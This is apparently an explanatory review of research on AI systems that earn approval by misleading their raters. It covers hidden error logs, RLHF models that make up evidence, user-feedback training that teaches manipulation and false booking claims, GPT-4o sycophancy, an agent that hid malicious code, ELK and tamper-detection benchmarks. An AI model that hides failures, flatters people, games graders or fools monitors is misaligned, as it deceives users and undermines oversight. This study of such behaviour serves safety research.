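At a trust of 90 percent, the quiet log looks 4.5 points better than this. The learner divides by 0.9 to get 5 points, the amount a silent success adds. At a trust of 10 percent, the log looks only 0.5 points better, and dividing by 0.1 gives 5 again.

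### Four comparisons

Lang and colleagues compared an uninformed learner with one that knew the person's beliefs, setting r = 1 throughout.

| Example | Chance of success | Person's belief | Uninformed learner | Informed learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | Suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | Suspicion 0.9 | Installs and logs errors | Stops | Stops |
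| NumPy | 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Stops | Ordinary command | Ordinary command |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Trust 0.1 | Verbose logging | Ordinary command | Ordinary command |

The uninformed learner was wrong in all four cases, and the informed learner was right in three. But the theory explains only the two NumPy successes. Ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the informed learner's one correct answer there to luck.

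An informed learner can even do worse than an uninformed one. Suppose two actions look alike and are both worth 0, while a third looks different and is worth 1. The uninformed learner correctly chooses the third. An informed learner might conclude that the first is worth 10 and the second −10, and so choose the first. These values fit the feedback equally well. Lang and colleagues therefore call for learners that act cautiously when several return functions fit the feedback.

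### How well the learner must know the person

No learner will know a person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief matrix causes only a small error in the inferred returns. If the matrix is off by at most ρ, then

‖inferred G − true G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where ‖·‖ measures size and Q depends on the matrix. Q grows when the matrix is hard to invert, which happens when different logs lead the person to similar beliefs.

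For the sensor that is wrong a third of the time, Q is 981, so an error of ρ = 0.01 gives a bound nearly ten times G. Lang and colleagues also give a tighter bound for square matrices like this one, which limits the error to 18 percent of G. Direct calculation shows that it can't exceed about 3 percent. The result is therefore reassuring about very small errors, but its general bound is too loose for developers to work out how accurate they have to be. Filan suggested working out a concrete algorithm to find out which misunderstandings of a person cause which problems.

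In the NumPy example, if the person's trust is really 10 percent but the learner assumes 20 percent, it divides the half point by 0.2 instead of 0.1 and estimates that a silent success is worth 2.5 points. It then values the ordinary command at 0.75 points and verbose logging at 1.5, so it chooses verbose logging, just as it would if it ignored the person's beliefs. With these values, the learner makes this mistake whenever it overestimates trust by more than a quarter, which is only 2.5 percentage points when the true trust is 10 percent.

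Beliefs also vary from person to person. A full belief matrix needs a number for every pairing of a log with a run, which is infeasible for an assistant whose logs are thousands of lines long. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features of a run that people care about. Lang and Forré apply this idea by representing a person's belief as a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, though their examples are still theoretical.

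Emmons proposed an easier experiment. A language model can probably predict what a person would conclude from a log with the errors removed, so developers could attach its prediction to each run when they fit the reward model. Emmons presented this as an idea to test, not a result.

Developers can also help people see more of what the assistant did, for example with tools that show its actions on the computer. Such tools cost money to build and take up raters' time. Filan added that the relevance of the extra information matters more than the amount, since a detailed account of the colour of a robot's arm won't improve anyone's feedback.

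### Would an accurate observer be fooled?

One objection is that the person in these examples doesn't understand the assistant. As the first section noted, J_obs = J for an observer who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. Such an observer can misjudge a single run, but their errors cancel out across runs, because the share of the policy's quiet logs that hide failures is exactly the share they expect.

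With p = 0.5 and r = 1, someone who knows that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides errors will recognise every quiet log as a failure and value it at −5. They will correctly value the policy at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 points, less than the 3.5 for logging errors. On this view, a person who misjudges the policy does so more because they don't know it than because the log is narrow.

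Lang and colleagues reply that the assumption is unrealistic. When Filan raised the objection, Emmons accepted that nothing goes wrong if believed and true returns are always equal, but argued that good reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. For example, a robot might wash the dishes in a room without a camera. Even if the person rating it has a well-calibrated idea of what usually happens there, the robot can raise its rating by bringing out a clean porcelain plate to show them, at the risk of dropping it.

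The NumPy example makes this reply more precise. Suppose the person correctly predicts what the trained assistant will do. Training never selects the ordinary command, so the trained assistant produces a quiet log only when it has stopped. The person's trust should therefore be zero, and at zero trust training selects verbose logging. The person is right about everything the trained assistant does but still gets 1.5 points instead of 2.

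To get the other half point, they would have to value a quiet log more when it came from a policy that uses the ordinary command than from one that stops. They would need to know which policy produced each log, including every policy that training tries along the way, so correctly predicting the final policy isn't enough. A rater comparing two logs can hardly know this much, so the objection describes a real exception but not a practical solution.

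Filan observed that someone who thinks a robot is probably deceptive will get one that overjustifies, while someone who thinks deception very unlikely will get one that deceives. People could try to use this by rating with more suspicion than they feel. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and r = 1, anyone who rates as if their suspicion were above 83 percent gets the best policy, whatever they believe.

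But sometimes no way of rating results favours the better action. Lang and colleagues describe two actions whose results look identical, except that the better action occasionally slips and produces a third, visibly different result. If raters prefer the shared appearance, the worse action rates higher because it produces that appearance every time. If they prefer the third result, the policy aims for that directly instead of taking the better action.

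### What the model leaves out

The ratings of these logs came entirely from the simulated person, who supplied exact choice percentages for all 28 pairs of runs. The learner trained on those percentages for 113,400 updates. The experiments are good evidence that the algebra is right, but they can't show how often deployed assistants hide their errors or how suspicious real users are.

Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't calculate average returns over every run that might have happened, or choose according to a neat formula. They argue that their choice rule favours the learner, because it lets the learner recover exactly how much the person values each log, and they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in their model. This is plausible for noisy or careless ratings, but less clear for people who react to a quiet log by opening the file and checking, which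 the model doesn't allow.

The theorem also requires that a given state always produce the same messages. If the messages are random, the learner's data on choice percentages are averages over several possible logs, so it can't infer J_obs from them in the same way.

Finally, the messages depend only on the state of the computer and not directly on anything the assistant says. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that their assets are growing. Their model excludes such false assurances, so the assistant in their examples can remove a line from the log but can't add one.

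## Language models trained on human approval

A language model produces text, so it can supply the missing report that an installation succeeded and then give reasons to believe it. People who rate such answers are often rating the model's own account of its work.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate. They trained small models on two tasks and paid people to judge the answers. The judges accepted far more wrong answers after training than before. Three other researchers later found faults in the training that may explain much of this increase.

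### Two tasks and 45 judges

In the reading task, the model answers questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it has to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

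Wen and colleagues started with models of seven billion parameters that had learned to imitate good answers. They then applied reinforcement learning, using one of three rewards:

- for reading, a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments;
- also for reading, a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models;
- for programming, a point for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

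The programming reward is a hand-built observer model. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program that passes two simple tests will probably win their approval. The reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, which is nearly as high as the correlation between one judge and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

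Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the reading questions, and ten students judged the programs. The readers could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, and most people would need more than ten minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct judgments, never saw the same question twice and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

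Training hardly changed the share of correct answers. The judges' verdicts changed much more.

| Reward used in training | Approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

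The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Acceptance of these wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. The judges in the first row ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The error split from the previous section shows where the extra approval came from. Here an answer's true value is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its perceived value is the judges' verdict. E⁺ is then the share of all answers that judges wrongly accept, and E⁻ is the share they wrongly reject. The difference E⁺ − E⁻ equals approval minus correctness, and the sum E⁺ + E⁻ is the judges' error rate. If correctness stayed the same, E⁺ rose by about 14 percentage points in the programming task while E⁻ did not change. In the first row, E⁺ rose by about 11 points and E⁻ by about 5, so these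 judges also rejected more right answers. This resembles deceptive inflation, except that the comparison is with the model before training instead of the best possible model.

### How wrong answers won approval

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant at first, but they were more persuasive after training. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model supported its answer with invented statistics about the British and Australian economies, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which made it harder for judges to catch the error by checking the text.

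Before training, contradictions exposed many of the model's wrong answers. An argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read because they had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). A judge who can't follow a program has to rely on tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing simple ones. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote, but its pass rate on the dataset's own tests was 26.8 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for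 the untrained model's program.

Judges often looked first for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, which would normally be an improvement, but the mistakes had also been a clue that a program was wrong.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in judges' errors. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. Error rates rose for 71, 76 and 90 percent of the individual judges in the three settings, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible people. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled judges far less often, which points to the reward as the cause.

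They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes score 99.3 percent, on a scale where chance is 50, when tested on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance. A developer who tests detectors only on deliberately corrupted models may therefore overrate them.

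### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment and began by rerunning its code. They reproduced the reading result, in which reward rises while accuracy falls slightly, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) explains what they think went wrong.

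The training code had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and found that for 86 to 88 percent of questions the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage.

A model that answers the remaining 12 to 14 percent of questions correctly and guesses the rest will be right about 56 percent of the time. The original model started at about 52 percent, so it had very little room to improve. The reward model also couldn't check an argument against the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no sound basis for rewarding the right answer, even where the language model could have found it.

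In the first section's notation, J was almost fixed, so J_obs could rise only through evaluation error. The reading experiment shows how training on approval affects a model that usually can't find the answer. It's much weaker evidence about a model that could also raise its score by finding the answer.

The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

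Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. The original model, Llama 2, can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe an automatic check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose.

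To isolate the effect of the passages, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but withheld the full text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages account for much of the gain. They say reward hacking disappeared even in this version, by which they mean that accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. This test is narrow, because a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance.

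They didn't repeat the human study, so it's still unknown whether people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes more convincing than its earlier ones. They also didn't rerun the other two settings or test the new model and the new instructions separately. Each run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget.

Even if they did, the judges might be better off, because they could still accept fewer wrong answers in total. Suppose training makes each wrong answer more convincing by the amount in the second row of the table. Before training, 51 percent of answers are wrong and judges accept 46.7 percent of those, so 24 percent of all answers are wrong but accepted. After training, 28 percent are wrong and judges accept 70.2 percent of those, which comes to 20 percent of all answers.

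### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers replied that the reward's flaws were part of the design. They had not instructed the models to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it, so they still regard the effect on human judges as unintended. They argued that a person with little time can't check every answer against a long passage, and that a reward model without the passage simulates that person. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They described the work as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study it.

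The comparison with a hurried rater is reasonable and fits the account of partial observability in this literature, but it concerns only what the rater sees. It doesn't explain why the model itself should have to answer questions about a passage it can't read, when even Llama 2 could have processed more than eight times as much text. The paper also describes its training as a standard pipeline without mentioning either choice, so its readers couldn't take them into account.

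The human results still matter, because human judges who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. But the dispute weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and any estimate of how large the effect would be.

### Users who rate their own conversations

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say that training on feedback from users instead of paid annotators has already had this effect in commercial systems.

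Annotators are paid to rate answers to other people's questions, while users rate answers to their own, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and often before they know how things will turn out. Users know better than annotators what they wanted, but they also have more reason to enjoy a reply that flatters or reassures them. Companies like user feedback because it's free, tracks customer satisfaction and could help them tailor a chatbot to each person.

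An earlier study that Carroll helped lead, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training. In each round, the program collected conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more like those the users liked most and fewer like those they liked least. The study used 128,000 different conversation openings across four settings.

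| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

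Researchers call the behaviour in the last row sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The booking setting is closest to the software assistant with its hidden error messages. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so training made it stop doing so. Instead, it sometimes said that the booking had gone through, sometimes tried to discourage the user from taking the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, and sometimes asked for more details as if it hadn't tried to book yet. A monitor that checked only for false claims of success would miss the last two responses.

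Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the training method can find new strategies only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. Small differences in wording were apparently enough, as small differences in habit were for the owner's ten cleaning robots.

In the study's most worrying result, the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement only to users who would respond well to it. Even when Williams and colleagues made just 2 percent of users in the therapy setting respond this way, the chatbot recognised them from their background information and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none from this group, and would otherwise probably see only a few.

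However, the clues were unusually strong. The researchers had another language model write each user's background and asked it to imply that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people seldom describe themselves this way, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversations may have other evidence of vulnerability.

Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples throughout training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

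When the researchers gave the chatbots a private space to reason in, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, it justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. Someone checking it for bad intent might find what looks like a sincere argument for the harmful advice.

The researchers simulated every user in this study and chose settings in which they expected trouble. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users have a good experience after making the harmful choice. The study is good evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many real users reward them.

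### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

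For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user ratings. The frank reply wins as long as user ratings have less than 40 percent of the total weight. Suppose that weight starts at 25 percent, and two changes would each add 10 percentage points. Each change is harmless when tested alone, because the weight reaches only 35 percent. Together they raise it to 45 percent, and training begins to favour flattery.

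OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on flattery because OpenAI's trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that produced the new reward. The trials also measure which answers users prefer and how much they use the model. If users overrate flattery, the error appears in both training and testing, so a higher trial score may show only that training has raised J_obs. The expert testers had no figures, but their judgement was more independent of the reward.

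OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces part of the company's first statement, in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over a behavioural problem even when user trials look good.

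Unlike the work of Williams and colleagues, the case involved real users and a widely used product. But OpenAI published no measurements of the flattery and didn't separate the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes. The users could also read every word of the replies they rated, so any errors in their ratings came from enjoying the reply or not foreseeing its effects, rather than from anything hidden from them.

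### Models that reason about the grader

These results don't require a model to know that it is being rated, but some newer models do reason about this. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on that.

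In one of Meinke's examples, a model notices that it could pass a programming task's tests by writing the expected answers directly into the program. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it does the task properly. The result is what the designers wanted, but the model would have cheated if it had thought the trick would work. A tester who saw only the proper solution could not tell this model from one that had never considered cheating.

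Paul Christiano claimed in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026, that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Christiano's main example came from a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. The agent then hid what it had done from the person maintaining the software, and set up a second agent that posed as a user of the product and supported the request.

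That is a single incident retold in a lecture, so it can't show how often agents do such things. The comparison of 15 automated judges in the first section covers many more runs, and those judges tended to be more lenient towards the failures of better agents. But the comparison measured the judges' mistakes and didn't establish whether the agents had overstated what they had done.

### How much harm to expect

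Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosts the lectures, argued that training doesn't teach an AI system to help people. In Field's summary, training gives the system an incentive to get a high score, and more complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano and Hinton called RLHF a temporary fix. Hinton added that people will struggle to supervise systems far more intelligent than they are.

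Christiano concludes from this and other concerns that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals of their own and make the important decisions, and people who want to stop them can't. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and told Patel that the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

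An earlier form of this worry appears in Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. It describes a slow catastrophe, in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, and a sudden one, in which training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. The slow catastrophe is a society-wide version of the problem with ratings.

The evidence in this section supports the first step of Christiano's argument, that a system can raise its score without helping anyone. A takeover also requires systems that pursue goals against people's wishes and are capable enough to succeed. We can learn little about either condition from a chatbot that invents a booking. The probabilities are an expert's judgement, and nobody has derived them from experiments like these.

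Chandna and colleagues are less pessimistic about standard RLHF with paid annotators. They consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the original experiment is weak evidence of how often such training misleads people today. They doubt that the original model would have learned to mislead as much if it could have read the passages, because it could have earned so much reward by being truthful. The inequality in the first section gives the same reason for optimism, since a misleading policy is unlikely to score highest when the model can find the right answer and the grader can recognise it. The GPT-4o episode partly fits this view, since users could see the flattery and the update lasted only a few days.

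The two views depend on how well graders can check the work. Christiano expects better graders to help for only a few more generations of models. The repaired experiment can't test this, because its reward model could compare every argument with the full passage. The people in the original study also had the full passage, but only three minutes to use it.

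## A vault watched through cameras

With more time, the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could have checked the answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a harder case, in which a person could look for as long as they liked without finding out whether the task had succeeded. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Christiano founded.

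Their example is a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of machinery for stopping thieves, but the owner doesn't know how to operate it and can only watch the room through a camera. An AI system runs the machinery instead, and chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge some of these predicted videos, and an observer model learns to predict their judgements.
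3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the judges can rely only on the picture. It shows a diamond if the machinery stops the thief, but also if there is a replica on the pedestal or a photograph in front of the lens.

Suppose the best honest plan stops the thief 95 percent of the time, while a photograph over the lens gives the right picture 99 percent of the time. The search selects the photograph, just as the owner's ratings favoured the staged cleaning robot. The simulated hand found its trick by trial and error in front of one camera, but this system could find a trick by prediction alone, before anyone had seen it tried.

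Stuart Armstrong had earlier described the same danger on the scale of whole futures. Suppose a malicious AI designs a future that passes every inspection a person might make, while hiding as much suffering as possible. Armstrong calls this a siren world. Such a future is possible whether or not an AI designs it, so a person who searches all possible futures for the one that looks best may choose it.

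Armstrong advises searching less, for example by taking the first acceptable future, or by considering only the 33 million or so futures that can follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. The vault's owner could likewise do without a system that searches for plans nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but worry that such systems may work so well that someone will build them anyway.

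### Two reporters

Researchers look inside the predictor for information about tampering. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief covers the lens, its calculations must somewhere take the covering into account. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering. The problem of getting a system to report such knowledge is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A true answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would let the owner reject the plan without understanding the trick.

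The obvious approach is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers train it on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer harder questions truthfully.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

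| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief covers the lens with a crooked photograph | No | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief covers the lens with a perfect photograph | No | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The reporters' answers differ only in the last row, which developers can't use for training because they don't know the right answer. If the developers choose the human simulator by accident, the system can again score well by fooling the camera.

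Mistaken labels make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and tampering fools them in ten. The human simulator makes the same ten mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator gets those ten cases right and so matches only 990.

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for any conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce a bad reporter. They want a method for which no such situation can be found, because they fear that a method that only works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

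One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that checked all hundred flaws would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

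### More cameras, and a hidden one

Sceptics may doubt that any plan could fool every sensor at once. If a random plan had a 10 percent chance of fooling each of five cameras, it would fool all five only once in 100,000 times. The owner could also add scales and microphones, or point the cameras at one another.

These odds are less reassuring when the system searches ten million plans, because about 100 of them would fool all five cameras. The cameras also may not fail independently. They might share a recorder, and a good replica would fool them all without anyone touching them.

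Christiano and colleagues still recommend having many independent sensors, but they object to relying on them because nobody can say in advance how many will be enough for a more capable system. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous for an owner to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. This reply shows that total tampering is possible, which is enough for their worst-case method, but not that it is likely. Experiments so far have produced simpler cases of tampering, such as a simulated agent that learned to block a camera.

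Another suggestion is to install a second sensor on a separate circuit and withhold its data from training. The system has no reason to plan around a sensor missing from its model of the vault, so the owner can use that sensor to check whether the diamond is really safe.

This is a useful test, but a replica on the pedestal might fool the hidden sensor too. The sensor also becomes less reliable each time developers act on what it shows. Suppose they keep building systems that tamper, each with a 5 percent chance of fooling the sensor by luck. If they discard every system the sensor catches and build another, the chance that at least one in 20 fools it is 64 percent. If they train on the sensor's readings, they reward systems for fooling it, just as training on the camera footage rewards systems for fooling the cameras.

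### Rewarding consistent answers

A human simulator judges each case separately, which can make its answers inconsistent. Sam Marks, one of the winners of the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 competition for solutions to ELK, tried to exploit this inconsistency. The center's *ELK prize results* illustrate the idea with a thief who blocks the camera's view by raising a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The first attempt takes a second and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about two milliseconds and falls between two frames of video.

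The direct translator gives the same answer for all ten attempts, because the diamond is gone each time. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer sharply and would be penalised for it.

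Consistency checks can take other forms, but people have to be able to apply them, and a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass. Christiano and colleagues see some hope because keeping false stories consistent across many cases might take more computation than answering honestly, so training could favour an honest reporter. They describe their own argument against this hope as far from conclusive.

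The competition's most common winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, because they contain facts that the video doesn't show. But a dishonest reporter could also help by using its answers as a code. For example, if nobody can check its answers about the far side of the moon, it can give any answers to those questions, and the second AI can learn what each one stands for.

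The competition drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample published so far, which is easier than solving the problem. The organisers had already considered most of the approaches, and they described further counterexamples to the winning proposals.

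### Looking right for the normal reason

Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a different approach that doesn't require a reporter. Developers would start with cases in which the diamond is known to be safe and find out why the predictor forecasts that it will appear on camera. For any new plan, they would then check whether the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for the same reason.

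Normally, a diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation no longer applies, so the check should raise an alarm, even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap is a very large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

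This method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether the predictor is working in an unusual way, rather than whether its input is unusual. The normal explanation of how the predictor works can fail for a plan that looks ordinary and hold for one that looks odd. Developers also don't need to think of the trick beforehand, whereas they did with the white lines in the simulated hand's scene.

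Nobody has a precise definition of an "explanation" that fits this purpose. Even with one, developers would have to find the explanation inside a large neural network, and the Alignment Research Center thinks there is a good chance that this is impossible. False alarms are another risk. If a system protects the diamond in an entirely new way, the prediction that the diamond will appear on camera might also have a new explanation, and an owner who rejected every such plan would lose much of the benefit of having the system.

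### Tests on tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into something researchers can experiment on. Their main dataset consists of short computer programs in which a "vault" is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each change the list, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the other two measurements, so all three wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

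For each version of this dataset, a detector learns from 5,000 trusted programs without successful tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted programs give three false readings, and the training data omits the true answers for all the untrusted programs. Researchers score the detector by AUROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

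Three more datasets have the same structure.

| Dataset | What the measurements cover | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Shine, hardness and printed description | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three ways for an auditor to check the money | 3,825 | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
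| Edited texts | Three signs that an editing rule was applied | 5,313 | The best technique beat the baselines but not by enough to match training on true answers |
| Programming functions | Between 5 and 10 test cases | 113,560 | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

It is unclear how good the vault result is, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that the four techniques come close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they don't.

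One of their more successful techniques learns from failed tampering. If a thief hacks one of two cameras, the two recordings will contradict each other. The technique trains a probe on the predictor's internal activity to recognise contradictory measurements, then uses it to flag cases in which the measurements agree but the activity looks similar to that in the contradictory cases. Owners therefore have another reason to install several sensors, because even sensors that a skilled thief can fool will expose clumsier attempts, which the probe can learn from.

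The technique works only if failed attempts leave clear traces, and they don't in the text and programming datasets. It also can't easily distinguish a system that tampers from one that protects the sensors from somebody else's tampering. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into fixed datasets, so no system was learning to evade the detector. If developers trained a system to avoid alarms, it might learn to tamper in ways the detector misses.

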